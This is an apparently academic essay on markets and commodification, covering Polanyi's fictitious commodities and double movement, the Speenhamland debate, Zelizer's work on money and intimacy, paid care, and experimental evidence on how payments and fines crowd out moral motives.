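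A high price for timber does not create more land, but it gives an owner a reason to clear a hillside. The price does not include the cost of the resulting floods downstream. Polanyi lists polluted rivers, ruined neighbourhoods and the loss of the ability to grow food among the results of leaving nature to the market. An economist would call much of this an externality and might propose a tax. Polanyi could welcome the tax, but he would count it as an interference that a self-regulating market is supposed to do without.

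Treating money as a commodity also harms businesses. Suppose a mill sells £1,000 of cloth a year, spends £600 on wages and owes £300 in rent and interest, which leaves a profit of £100. If a shortage of money lowers prices by 20 percent, its sales fall to £800. If wages fall only 10 percent, to £540, while the rent and interest stay the same, the mill loses £40, although its cloth is as good as before. Money fits Polanyi's definition least well because miners do produce gold for sale. The definition fits banknotes and credit better.

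### Embeddedness and market society

An economy is embedded in society when custom, law, kinship or political duty sets the terms on which people work and exchange. Under the guilds, for example, craft and town rules fixed wages and the number of apprentices a master could take. Feudal land came with military and judicial functions, and law and custom determined whether its holder could transfer it. England did not repeal its Elizabethan statute on labour and apprenticeship until 1813–14.

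Polanyi thought that markets in earlier societies had been accessories to economic life, alongside other ways of allocating goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three others that he identified: reciprocity between people in symmetrical relationships, redistribution by a central authority, and production for one's own use.

In a market society, social relations have to fit the needs of the economy instead of the other way round. Later writers often contrast this with a market economy, meaning one that uses markets but keeps them within political limits. Polanyi uses "market economy" more strictly, for a system in which prices alone direct production and all incomes come from sales. He argues that such an economy can exist only in a market society, because it has to include labour and land, which are the people and surroundings that make up the society. No government may then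 support wages or rents for its own reasons, since that would interfere with the prices on which everything else depends.

No country has fully matched this description. In his foreword to the 2001 edition of *The Great Transformation*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who largely agrees with Polanyi, says there never was a truly free, self-regulating market system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that companies allocate work internally by hierarchy, so even the most commercial societies are not pure market economies. Polanyi's market society therefore describes the direction in which reformers pushed better than it describes any actual society.

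### The double movement

Polanyi describes nineteenth-century history as a double movement. The trading classes extended markets through free trade and laissez-faire, while other groups, especially workers and landowners, tried to limit the damage. Factory laws and unions protected workers, land laws and grain tariffs protected the countryside, and central banks protected businesses from sudden changes in the price level.

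Economic liberals blamed this protection on selfish interests and ignorant politicians. Polanyi answered that countries with very different politics had adopted similar measures. Germany was a pioneer of free trade at the start of the depression of 1873–86, but by its end it had tariffs, cartels and a general system of social insurance. He also pointed out that cheap grain from overseas had disrupted the lives of tens of millions of people in rural Europe, who had good reason to want protection.

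The similarity of protective measures across countries is evidence against a conspiracy but not against self-interest. Landowners across Europe faced the same cheap grain and stood to gain from the same tariffs, while the poor paid more for bread. Polanyi conceded that each restriction had beneficiaries whose extra profits or wages were a tax on everyone else. He thought the tax was often too high but that the protection could still be justified. His phrase "society protected itself" obscures the fact that a measure that protects one group can harm another.

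Protection also made markets less able to adjust. The gold standard, which required governments to keep their currencies at a fixed value, turned the conflict into a crisis. A government that borrowed for public works during a slump risked a fall in its currency, so governments came under pressure to cut wages and benefits instead. In Britain in 1931, the Labour government would neither cut social services nor leave gold, and it lost office. Its successors cut the services and then left gold. Polanyi describes similar episodes in Austria, Belgium, France and Germany, where labour parties left government "to save the currency".

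Polanyi traces fascism to a deadlock between workers, who had gained influence over the state, and employers, who controlled industry. Each side used its position against the other until neither politics nor the economy worked properly. A reaction against markets can thus produce unemployment insurance or a dictatorship, so the fact that a policy restrains the market is not enough to recommend it.

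### The historical claim and the moral claim

Polanyi's historical claim is that attempts to create self-regulating markets caused severe dislocation, which provoked protective measures and eventually a political breakdown. His moral claim is that people's lives and surroundings should not depend on price alone. Either claim can be accepted without the other. Someone who accepts the history could still think that industrial growth was worth the suffering, and someone who attributes tariffs entirely to lobbying could still believe that nobody should starve because demand for weavers has fallen.

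According to The Conversation's *The Great Transformation by Karl Polanyi is a classic critique of capitalism* (2024), Polanyi's moral objection is to the division of society into separate economic, political and religious spheres. Walzer's worry is almost the opposite, since he wants firmer boundaries between spheres.

Polanyi's definition of a commodity as something produced for sale cannot support his moral claim alone. Nobody produces wild mushrooms for sale, yet selling them is harmless, while manufacturers produce cigarettes for sale and do great harm. His argument depends on what happens to people, nature and businesses when price governs them. The definition mainly explains why adjusting the supply of labour or land differs from adjusting the supply of coats.

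Measuring the harm is also difficult. Polanyi denies that economic quantities measure social dislocation, so evidence that average wages rose would not refute him. This is reasonable, because a family can earn more after losing its home and neighbours and still be worse off. But he also claims that unrestrained markets would have destroyed society. Western countries all restrained them, so his closest evidence comes from the colonies. He says market methods arrived there by force, without protective measures, and reduced people to misery and often physical extinction. Conquest and foreign rule also harmed these people, which makes it hard to tell how much of the destruction markets caused.

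### Speenhamland and older markets

Historians have undermined Polanyi's account of English poor relief more than any other part of his argument. In May 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire entitled the poor to relief that varied with the price of bread and family size, and that could supplement wages. Polanyi thought that this system prevented a labour market from forming until Parliament abolished it in 1834, and that it discouraged honest work and demoralised the workers it was meant to help.

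Marx and Engels had already explained how such a supplement could backfire. If a farmer pays eight shillings a week and the parish adds four, he can cut the wage to seven and let the parish add five. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers 2003) traces the belief that this happened on a large scale to a Royal Commission report of 1834. The commissioners relied on an unsystematic questionnaire and on hundreds of stories from parish officials, mostly clergymen, and found what they had set out to find. Mark Blaug challenged the report in the 1960s, writing in *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* that the available evidence did not suggest that the old system had lowered wages, encouraged population growth or made farm workers less efficient.

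In *Before political economy*, Lanot and Tribe (2024) conclude that Polanyi unwittingly repeated the reformers' mythology and was wrong to see Speenhamland as a turning point. They found that people writing during the bad harvests of 1794–96 discussed grain prices and immediate relief. The arguments about pauperism that later writers associate with the period came afterwards.

The mistake had political consequences. When President Nixon's administration was considering a guaranteed income for poor families, an adviser circulated extracts from Polanyi's account as a warning against the policy, although Polanyi's book was an argument against unregulated markets. Nixon asked for an investigation into whether the history was accurate.

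Correcting the history weakens Polanyi's claim that a labour market appeared abruptly in 1834, but it helps his broader argument in one respect. In his account, poor relief was an early attempt to protect workers that harmed them. If the harm is largely a myth, poor relief looks more like the useful protection he favoured elsewhere. Block and Somers also describe widespread protests against the 1834 law, in which some conservatives joined the poor. This fits his claim that people resisted when the state removed their protection.

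Polanyi's contrast with earlier economies also needs qualification. Lanot and Tribe describe English farmers in the 1790s selling grain to merchants and millers at prices that changed from week to week, and keeping much of their wheat unthreshed for months before selling it. Polanyi could reply that grain is a genuine commodity, but farm workers were already selling their labour too, since the Speenhamland scale supplemented wages.

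Polanyi anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that the new system joined markets that already existed in more or less developed forms, and that markets for money and credit were already well advanced. For labour, he thought the decisive change was that workers now faced starvation if they refused the terms on offer. This was a real change, but only in how much workers depended on the market, so "great transformation" is too dramatic a name for it.

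### Emancipation as a third force

In *A triple movement?* (2013), the philosopher Nancy Fraser asks why the 2008 financial crisis did not produce a broad movement for social protection like that of the 1930s. She considers weak political leaders, the decline of organised labour and the reduced power of national governments, and finds each explanation incomplete. She thinks Polanyi's two-sided scheme leaves out movements whose main aim is to end domination.

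Feminists, for example, criticised welfare systems built around a "family wage", which supported a household through a male earner. This protected families from the market but kept wives dependent on their husbands. Anti-imperialists objected that rich countries paid for their citizens' protection partly at the expense of people in poor ones. Fraser calls the aim of these movements emancipation, as distinct from simply more protection or more markets.

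In Fraser's triple movement, markets, social protection and emancipation can each do good or harm, and each can ally with either of the others. A woman who gains access to a labour market may escape a husband's control, so markets and emancipation can work together. But an attack on oppressive welfare rules can also help people who want to abolish welfare. Fraser thinks that in the decades before she wrote, the leading emancipatory movements made free-market politics more appealing in this way. She wants them to ally with social protection instead, on terms that do not restore the old hierarchies.

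This corrects a serious weakness in Polanyi, who says much more about what markets destroy than about who was subordinate in the communities they disrupted. Her claim that the double movement had disappeared is less convincing. She mentions nationalist parties in France and Greece but dismisses them as backward-looking. Yet she counts fascist Europe among the responses to the crisis of the 1930s, so these parties could also be part of a new reaction, even though she rejects their aims.

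Fraser also reinterprets fictitious commodities in "structural" terms, arguing that markets use up things they depend on. Employers need healthy workers, for example, but none of them has to pay for raising the next generation. The usual reading is that labour, land and money are unsuitable for sale because of what they are. Fraser's reading avoids the problem of the mushrooms and explains why she includes childcare and carbon emissions among today's examples.

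### Whether data belongs on the list

Some of Polanyi's followers want to add knowledge to his list of fictitious commodities, but only some knowledge fits his definition, which requires that a thing was not produced for sale. People did not create their language to sell it, but a company may have developed a patented process for that reason.

Personal data is now the more prominent candidate. Cosmonaut's *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation* (2026) claims that data is becoming the fourth fictitious commodity and that platform companies are using algorithms to separate markets from society again. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) also rejects treating personal data as a tradable commodity, but because it sees the data as an emanation of the person. This reasoning is closer to Radin's argument about personhood than to Polanyi's argument about fictitious commodities, and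 it could be an objection to even a single sale.

A person who walks to work with a phone leaves a trail of locations. She does not walk in order to produce it, so in this respect the trail resembles labour, which is also part of living. But the company that records her movements may do so in order to sell the record, which is what changes hands. Companies can also store and copy the record, unlike a day's work. Whether the trail meets Polanyi's definition therefore depends on whether the walker or the company counts as its producer.

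Data fits Polanyi's account of the damage less well. An unemployed weaver goes hungry, but location records do no harm if they go unsold and unused, and deleting them may protect the person they describe. The danger comes from what a buyer does with them, such as tracking her or charging her more. The Transnational Institute's *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud*, which applies Polanyi to the data economy, describes fictitious commodities as an essential basis of human life, which location records are not. Data could still fit Fraser's structural reading if the trade makes people too distrustful to share information that hospitals or banks need, but supporters of this argument would have to show that this happens.

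"Data" also covers too many things for one answer. *Against Data Fixation* (2025) similarly argues that European data protection law, by regulating personal data as such, often misses the process that causes a problem and draws attention away from fields such as consumer and labour law. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes poorly paid workers who prepare data for AI systems, including people in Madagascar who work for customers in France. When such workers label images for a client, the labelled images are ordinary commodities by Polanyi's definition, because they are produced for sale. The fictitious commodity is the workers' labour, which Polanyi had already listed.

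## Whether money and intimacy can mix

Families now buy much of the childcare that Fraser counts among today's fictitious commodities, and many people fear that payment makes it less loving. They have similar fears about sex, friendship and marriage. In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer argues that these fears rest on a mistaken picture of how people live. People routinely mix money with close relationships and put a lot of effort into making the mixture work.

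### Three views

Zelizer calls a relationship intimate to the extent that it depends on knowledge or attention that outsiders cannot easily get. Marriages and friendships are intimate in this sense, and so are relationships between doctors and patients or nannies and parents. An intimate relationship need not be warm, since an abusive sexual relationship also fits the definition.

Zelizer divides earlier writers into two camps. The larger one holds that money and intimacy belong to separate spheres, "hostile worlds" that contaminate each other. In their view, payment turns care into a self-interested service, and affection corrupts business, as when a manager puts a lover on the payroll. She places Walzer in this camp because he counts love and sex among the things money should not buy.

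The other camp says intimacy is "nothing but" something else. For economists such as Posner, that is rational exchange. The economist David Friedman describes a long-married couple as a bilateral monopoly, because each has spent years learning to live with the other and would lose that investment by leaving. Other writers reduce intimacy to culture or to power. Kathleen Barry, for example, traces both prostitution and unpaid sex to men's coercion of women, so she does not think the payment is the problem. Zelizer accepts that economics, culture and power all matter, but thinks none of them alone can explain why people welcome one kind of payment in a relationship and reject another.

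Her own view, which she calls "connected lives", is that people distinguish their relationships from one another and decide which payments suit each. They take most care when two relationships are easy to confuse and confusing them would do harm. A courting couple, for instance, may share meals, presents and a bed, but they make sure that nobody, including themselves, takes them for a prostitute and a client.

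### Matching payments to relationships

Most people know many of these matches without thinking about them. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Dollar Is a Dollar Is Not a Dollar* points out that we tip a waiter but not a spouse, and may give an allowance to a child but rarely to a grandfather. A wedding guest can put $100 in a card, but leaving $100 on the table after dinner at the couple's home would insult them. An engagement ring is expensive, yet nobody thinks the man has bought his fiancée. In Zelizer's account, the couple use the ring to announce a change they have already made in their relationship.

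Payment can protect an intimate relationship. Zelizer quotes an American guide for psychotherapists that recommends ordinary fees and warns against barter, special billing and free or discounted treatment. Patients understand a standard fee, but a favour may leave them wondering what the therapist wants. The guide treats free treatment as a risk, although on the hostile worlds view it should be the purest kind.

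Paid care by relatives is harder to match to one kind of payment because the same sum can mean several things. Suppose a man sends his sister $500 a month while she looks after their mother. Zelizer distinguishes compensation, entitlements and gifts, and each would give the siblings different claims.

| If the $500 is | The sister can | The brother can |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Ask for more if the work increases | Complain if she does not do the work |
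| An entitlement, such as agreed support | Count on the money whatever hours she works | Object only if she no longer qualifies for it |
| A gift | Be grateful, but not demand another | Stop whenever he likes |

If the two never say which it is, they may not discover that they disagree until he stops paying or their mother dies. Courts then have to classify the relationship, and the result can depend more on that classification than on what the two wanted.

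In the 1840s Samuel Miller, a Louisiana planter, lived with Patsy, a woman he enslaved. When he fell ill, he arranged for her to be freed and gave her nine promissory notes of $3,000 each from the sale of his property. She sold them to a neighbour, and Miller's heirs claimed them. Under Louisiana law a wife could receive any gift, a concubine could receive movable property worth up to a tenth of the estate, and a slave could receive nothing. A jury upheld the gift because Patsy was free when she received the notes. In 1847 the state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, treating her as Miller's slave and concubine.

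Margaret Cruz's partner of almost twenty years, Patricia McAneney, died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The federal compensation fund doubled its award to about half a million dollars because McAneney had lived in a two-person household, but it paid all the money to McAneney's brother. Cruz sued him for at least $253,000. To prove the relationship, she cited the couple's shared mortgage, joint credit cards and life insurance policies, which were some of the best evidence of intimacy she had. In 2004 a New York judge ruled that she was entitled to at least part of the award.

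### Earmarking

People also divide money itself into kinds. In an earlier book, *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994), Zelizer had argued that people constantly earmark money, setting some apart for particular uses or people, whereas economists usually treat it as fungible, with any dollar able to replace any other. While the United States was working towards a single national currency, its citizens were inventing separate household monies, such as the child's allowance. In *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, Morduch (2015) gives the example of families who kept a wife's earnings apart from her husband's and had different rules for spending each. In a later summary, he says that the US Financial Diaries project found frequent earmarking among low- and moderate-income households at ten sites.

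Behavioural economists describe something similar as mental accounting, and have found that people spend a windfall more freely than the same amount of salary. Zelizer's explanation is more social. A woman may refuse to spend her late father's savings on a television because the money was his, and her sister may hold her to that.

Earmarking weakens one argument against sales. Agmon suggested that money troubles people because it makes a good comparable with everything else money can buy. If a family will spend a grandmother's gift only on education, they do not treat that money as comparable with a holiday. But earmarking is a habit, not a property of the money. The family can break its own rule to fix a leaking roof, and a shop will accept the grandmother's dollars like any others.

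### How death money became respectable

Zelizer came to the subject through life insurance, which many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought immoral. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* quotes a critic who accused it of "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction". Religious traditionalists thought people should trust God, not a contract, to provide for their families. In *Human Values and the Market*, Zelizer attributes the resistance largely to such values, which conflicted with putting a fixed sum on a death.

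Resistance to life insurance did not last. The historian Murphy reports that the total value of American policies rose from about $600,000 in 1830 to just under $5 million in 1840 and just under $100 million in 1850. Zelizer argues that insurance became acceptable as it became part of new ideas about death, rather than because people simply stopped regarding death as sacred. Its promoters presented a commercial product in religious terms. A policy could then look like a husband's last act of care for his family instead of a bet on his life.

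Murphy explains the growth of life insurance in the 1840s mainly by changes in law and business. Before 1840, a husband's creditors could claim the money his policy was meant to leave to his widow. An 1840 New York law let a wife insure her husband's life and protected the payment from his creditors, within limits, and other states copied it. New mutual companies, which shared profits with policyholders, also advertised much more aggressively. Sales stagnated for a decade after New York imposed heavy capital requirements on insurers in 1849. Moral attitudes are unlikely to have shifted suddenly that year, so they cannot explain the whole pattern.

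The two explanations overlap, however. Insurers had required anyone who insured another person's life to have a financial interest in it, and affection did not count. Under the New York law, as companies and courts interpreted it, a wife no longer had to prove such an interest. The law changed which relationship could justify the payment, which is the kind of change Zelizer's theory is about. The advertising may have worked partly by changing what people thought a policy meant.

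Wells used life insurance to argue, correctly, that moral discomfort with a market can fade. But a defender of the corruption objection could reply that people also stop noticing a loss once they get used to it. The sales figures cannot settle this because they don't measure how people thought about the dead.

### Why "sold" is too coarse a category

Zelizer's work poses a problem for Anderson and Sandel's corruption objection. If she is right, "selling" covers too many arrangements to judge them all together. A nanny's wage, a surrogate's expenses and a divorced wife's alimony are all payments connected with intimacy, but they create different duties and express different attitudes. A critic would therefore have to specify which payments are corrupting, and in which relationships.

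Anderson can accept much of this, since on her definition a good is a commodity only when market norms alone govern it, and Zelizer's cases suggest that few payments between intimates meet that condition. The cases also create a difficulty for Brennan and Jaworski. Their principle, "If you may do it for free, you may do it for money," treats all money as alike, but people who readily accept support from a spouse may find an hourly wage from that spouse intolerable. Brennan and Jaworski would call this a convention that people could change. They may be right, but a couple who live by the convention still have to deal with what the wage would mean to them now.

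Zelizer gives better evidence that money and intimacy can coexist than of how often they do so without harm. She chose exceptionally well-documented legal disputes from several hundred cases and says they are not a representative sample. Her claim that close studies "invariably" find that money leaves intimate ties intact is too strong for that evidence.

### What a good match leaves open

A payment can fit a relationship perfectly even when the relationship is unjust. Louisiana's rules precisely matched gifts to wives, concubines and slaves. In *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, a 2016 symposium, the sociologist Marion Fourcade argues that such distinctions also rank people. The different ways men pay a wife, a mistress and a prostitute help maintain a gender order that none of the three women chose.

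Zelizer separates descriptions from moral judgements and agrees that disputes about money and intimacy often involve inequality and exploitation. She thinks reformers need an accurate account of what people do before they can improve it. This is a fair defence of her method, but it also means that the idea of connected lives is not enough on its own to decide which payments to permit. If a practice is widespread and stable, critics can no longer argue that it must destroy the relationship, but they can still object to the kind of relationship it sustains.

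Matching also depends on boundaries, because people can only choose the right payment if they regard other payments as wrong. Zelizer says that they use "hostile worlds" language to draw these boundaries. A father who employs his daughter, for example, may insist that business is business so that neither of them confuses her wages with her allowance. The anthropologist Florence Weber, writing in the same symposium, had earlier criticised scholars for separating love from interest. In her research, however, she then found people who badly needed settings where calculation was forbidden, because the boundary protected them from exploitation and abuse.

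Weber's point supports part of Walzer's position. Some exchanges need to be blocked, even if money and love are not inherently incompatible. But the boundary she describes separates kinds of relationship rather than kinds of good, and people can change it. Anyone who wants to keep a particular boundary has to explain whom it protects.

The sociologist Eva Illouz worries instead that market attitudes have entered intimate life. Someone can reject people on a dating site as she would reject shoes, without paying any of them. A study of payments would not detect this, so Zelizer's evidence does not refute it. Illouz's worry is closer to Radin's broad sense of commodification, and it is harder to test. Families compared suitors' land and income long before dating sites existed, so calculation in courtship does not by itself show that anything has changed. Zelizer does accept that a transaction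 can alter relationships once it becomes common. The growth of commercial childcare, for example, has led people to renegotiate what it means to be a parent.

### Whether paid care is worse care

Childcare and care for the elderly are the most important practical test, because so much of this work has moved from families to paid workers. Folbre and Nelson (2000), in *For Love or Money--Or Both?*, argue that this change carries risks and possible benefits that depend on the context in which the market operates, so nobody can judge it from general principles about what markets suit.

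Carers tend to earn less than other workers. Folbre (2022) describes American survey data in which most caring occupations paid less than others, even after allowing for many other differences. In two papers, researchers using British data found much the same but doubted the theory behind the research. Folbre thinks part of the doubt comes from a reluctance to see how similar paid and unpaid care are. The pay gap alone does not show whether employers undervalue emotional skill or carers accept less because they find the work rewarding.

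Low pay is a poor way to attract only those who really care, though some people defend it on those grounds. Suppose a nursing home pays $15 an hour. A devoted carer whose husband earns well might take the job. An equally devoted carer with two children to support might need $20 and have to work elsewhere, while someone who dislikes the work might accept $15 because she has no other offer.

Evidence also suggests that poor working conditions lead to worse care. In *For Love and Money*, Howes, Leana and Smith found low wages, high turnover and inadequate training among American care workers, and the book links poor job quality to poorer care for children and adults. This counts against the idea that care improves when money is kept out of it. However, the book does not isolate the effect of pay, since the worst-paid jobs also had other faults, and it does not show that a paid carer is as good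 as a loving relative.

Unpaid care is not always given freely out of love either. Bianchi, Folbre and Wolf, in the same book, found that low-income American families relied more on unpaid relatives than affluent families did. Some of those relatives would no doubt choose to provide care anyway, but others do it because the family cannot afford help. Public policy can make their position worse. Folbre notes that American assistance programmes for poor parents count care as work only when somebody pays for it. They don't count a single mother as working when she looks after her own child, but they would if she looked after her neighbour's child for a wage.

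## What payment does to motives and moral restraint

Zelizer's cases show that money and affection can coexist, but they do not show whether people who used to help for free become less willing once someone pays them. Economists and psychologists have tested this directly, and they use the term "crowding out" when a payment or fine weakens a moral or intrinsic motive. Radin's domino argument depends on this effect, since she feared that a market price for blood would make donors less inclined to give. A separate worry is that trading makes people less scrupulous, whatever they trade.

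### The two effects of a payment

A payment gives people a new reason to do something, and it can also change the reasons they already had. Behaviour gets worse only if the payment weakens the old reasons by more than the new one adds.

Suppose 100 people in a town give blood without pay, and the hospital starts to offer $10. The money attracts 30 new donors. If it puts off 10 of the regular donors, some crowding out has occurred, but the hospital now has 120 donors. If it puts off 40, the hospital has 90. People who say that payment undermines altruism could mean either outcome, but only the second leaves the hospital with fewer donors than before it offered payment.

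Similarly, a fine makes an act more expensive but may also remove the guilt that had discouraged people from doing it.

Most studies measure what people do and cannot observe their motives. A fall in donations after payment is introduced is therefore good evidence of crowding out, but a rise does not rule it out, because the money may have attracted more donors than it discouraged.

### How a payment can weaken a motive

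Researchers have proposed several explanations of crowding out, and they differ on what would restore the old behaviour.

| Explanation | What the payment changes | What might restore the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | People come to see a favour or a duty as a purchase | Ending the payment, unless the new view persists |
| Lost credit | Nobody can tell whether a helper is generous or wants the money | Letting people pass the money to charity |
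| Information | People learn something from the offer, such as that a task is unpleasant or a penalty is mild | New information that corrects what they inferred |
| Changed preferences | People come to care less about the activity itself | Nothing quick, since the motive has gone |

The information explanation needs no change in anyone's values. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole describe their earlier model, in which a large reward conveys bad news. A child whose parents promise her money for finishing a book may conclude that the book is dull or that they doubt her ability. Bénabou and Tirole think the model applies to schools and workplaces but not to blood donation, where the organiser has no private knowledge of the donor.

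*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), by the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, reviews experiments on crowding out and distinguishes two kinds of incentive. Some change how people see the situation only while the incentive is in place. Others change the preferences that people carry into later situations. Sandel and Anderson would worry more about these lasting changes, which are harder to detect because researchers have to follow people after the payments stop.

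### Losing credit for generosity

In Bénabou and Tirole's main model, people help because they care about the cause, want the reward, and want to look generous to others or to themselves. Observers see only what a person does. They can infer that someone who gives blood unpaid cares about the cause, but a donor who receives $50 may need the money, so she gets less credit for the same act.

In a simple version, which leaves out the fear of looking greedy, the average contribution is

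*A* + *my* + *R* / (1 + *θ*²*y*²)

Here *y* is the payment, *A* is how much people care about the cause on average, *m* is how much they value money, and *R* is how strongly they want to look generous. *θ* measures how widely people differ in their desire for money, relative to how widely they differ in generosity. As the payment rises, the term *my* grows and the last term, which is the effect of wanting credit, shrinks. If everyone wanted money equally, *θ* would be zero and the payment would not reduce the credit people get, because observers could allow exactly for its effect.

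The next table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations (*A* = 4, *m* = 3 and *θ* = 0.2). The units are arbitrary.

| Payment | No wish to look generous (*R* = 0) | Moderate wish (*R* = 20) | Strong wish (*R* = 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| 5 | 19 | 29 | 41 |
| 10 | 34 | 38 | 43 |
| 15 | 49 | 51 | 53 |

In the middle column, a payment of 5 cuts the effect of wanting credit from 20 to 10, but contributions rise because the money adds 15. In the last column, the same payment reduces contributions, and the organiser has to offer about 13 to bring them back to the level without payment. When people care strongly about their image, a small payment can therefore lead to lower contributions than a large payment or none.

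Support for Bénabou and Tirole's model comes from an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men agreed. When participants were offered about $7, 30 percent of the women and 37 percent of the men agreed, though the increase among men was not statistically significant. When participants could give the fee to a cancer charity, 53 percent of the women and 33 percent of the men agreed.

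The recovery among women fits the lost-credit explanation well. If the fee had put them off by suggesting that giving blood was unpleasant, the option to donate the fee should not have helped. But Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference between the sexes by supposing that women care more about appearing compassionate, and the figures they report do not test that assumption separately. The groups were also small, averaging about 40 people of each sex per condition.

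Other evidence suggests that people want credit for doing their duty. When Switzerland introduced voting by post, voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Patricia Funk found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes.

Offering payment can also affect donors who do not want it. Refusing money in front of others can look like a bid for admiration, and Bénabou and Tirole's model shows that this suspicion can lead people to accept rewards they would otherwise turn down. This complicates an obvious reply to Radin, that donors who dislike the payment could refuse it and go on giving as before.

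### The late parents of Haifa

In the best-known field study of crowding out, *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) examined the effect of a fine by following ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract included no consequences for lateness.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

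| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The fine was low, about what a babysitter earned in half an hour, but the low amount alone cannot explain the rise, because coming late had previously cost nothing.

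The first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would respond to repeated lateness, and it might even have excluded their child. Once the centre announced a fine, they inferred that nothing worse would happen. They tested this by coming late more often over the next few weeks, and they kept doing so after the fine ended because they still believed that the owner was lenient. Under this explanation, even perfectly selfish parents would have behaved the same way.

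On the second explanation, parents had regarded the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy as often as they liked. This explanation is much closer to what critics of commodification fear, but it suggests that parents should have become more punctual again once the fine ended. To explain why they did not, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right.

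The information explanation accounts for the last four weeks with fewer assumptions. The study is therefore good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but much weaker evidence that the fine backfired by commodifying the teacher's time. Four weeks is also too short to show a permanent change.

The result may not be common either. In later online surveys, people asked to imagine a similar day-care centre said they would come late less often if there was a fine. They returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended, with little sign that it had weakened their sense of obligation. Imagining a fine is different from paying one to a centre one visits every day, so these surveys do not refute the Haifa study, but they make it risky to generalise from that study.

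Gneezy and Rustichini also report an experiment with rewards, in which everyone received 60 shekels for answering 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some were offered nothing more, while others could earn an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those who could earn 0.10 did worse than every other group, including those offered no bonus. This fits the idea that a tiny payment can be worse than none, although here too the participants may have concluded something from the offer, for example that their answers did not matter much.

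### Compensation for a nuclear waste site

Few people want to live near a nuclear waste site, and the standard economic advice is to compensate the residents. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this advice by interviewing residents of Swiss communities where the authorities might build a site. Just over half were willing to accept it. When the interviewers repeated the question with an offer of yearly compensation, only about a quarter were.

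Their model assumes that each resident chooses a level of support *S* to maximise

*p*(*S*)[*B* − *C* + *E*] + *D*(*E*, *S*) − *K*(*S*)

The first part is the chance that the site goes ahead, multiplied by what the resident would then gain: its benefits *B*, minus its costs *C*, plus the compensation *E*. *K* is the cost of supporting the site. *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, which may shrink as the compensation grows. Without *D*, more compensation could only increase support. A resident who would have accepted the site because it had to go somewhere may feel that the offer makes her acceptance a sale rather than a sacrifice.

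This fall is larger than in most studies of crowding out, and the issue matters a great deal to the people involved. But a generous offer might also suggest that the site is dangerous, so the civic-duty explanation depends on people's estimates of the risk staying the same. Some residents may also have refused because they hoped for a higher offer, or because they did not want to tell an interviewer that money could change their minds. Their answers were not binding, and someone who rejects a hypothetical payment might accept a real one.

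### Titmuss and the gift of blood

Much of this research began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in England, where virtually all donors were unpaid, with donation in the United States. *Blood Money* (1971), a review of the book, reports his estimate that only 7 percent of American donors were voluntary community donors, while 47 percent were paid or professional.

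Titmuss argued that paying for blood made it less safe. According to Healy's summary of the argument in *Last Best Gifts*, hepatitis was a chronic problem in the American blood supply and almost entirely absent in England. People who sell blood have a reason to lie about their health, and those most likely to sell it are also the most likely to carry disease. In Anderson's terms, this would be instrumental corruption. Titmuss also claimed that commercial suppliers drove volunteers away.

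His evidence on safety was better than his evidence on supply. Stewart notes that donations in England and Wales rose from just under half a million a year in the late 1940s to about 1.5 million by the late 1960s. This shows that an unpaid system can grow, but not that payment would have prevented the growth. England and Wales also had a national blood service, while the United States had no national or state programme, so comparing the countries cannot separate the effect of payment from that of organisation.

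McLean and Poulton, in *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market*, called Titmuss's argument "badly put and fiercely attacked, but substantially correct", and thought that AIDS had tragically reinforced his main point. Paying for blood is most dangerous when a disease is new and has no test, because doctors then have to rely on donors to be honest about their health. Once a reliable test exists, a seller's reason to lie matters less.

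### What happened when blood services offered rewards

More recent researchers have tested rewards on actual blood donors. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed this work in *Science* in 2013. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes their finding that 18 of the 19 rewards studied increased donations, and that more valuable rewards had larger effects. The exception was a free cholesterol test. The reviewers found no effect on safety for the 15 rewards with safety data, and no lasting fall in donations after the rewards ended.

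Macis thinks earlier researchers reached a different conclusion because they relied first on uncontrolled studies of unrepresentative groups, and then on surveys and hypothetical questions. People may say that money would put them off and then give blood anyway when a reward is available. This is a good reason to trust the field trials more, though the same three economists carried out several of the studies they reviewed.

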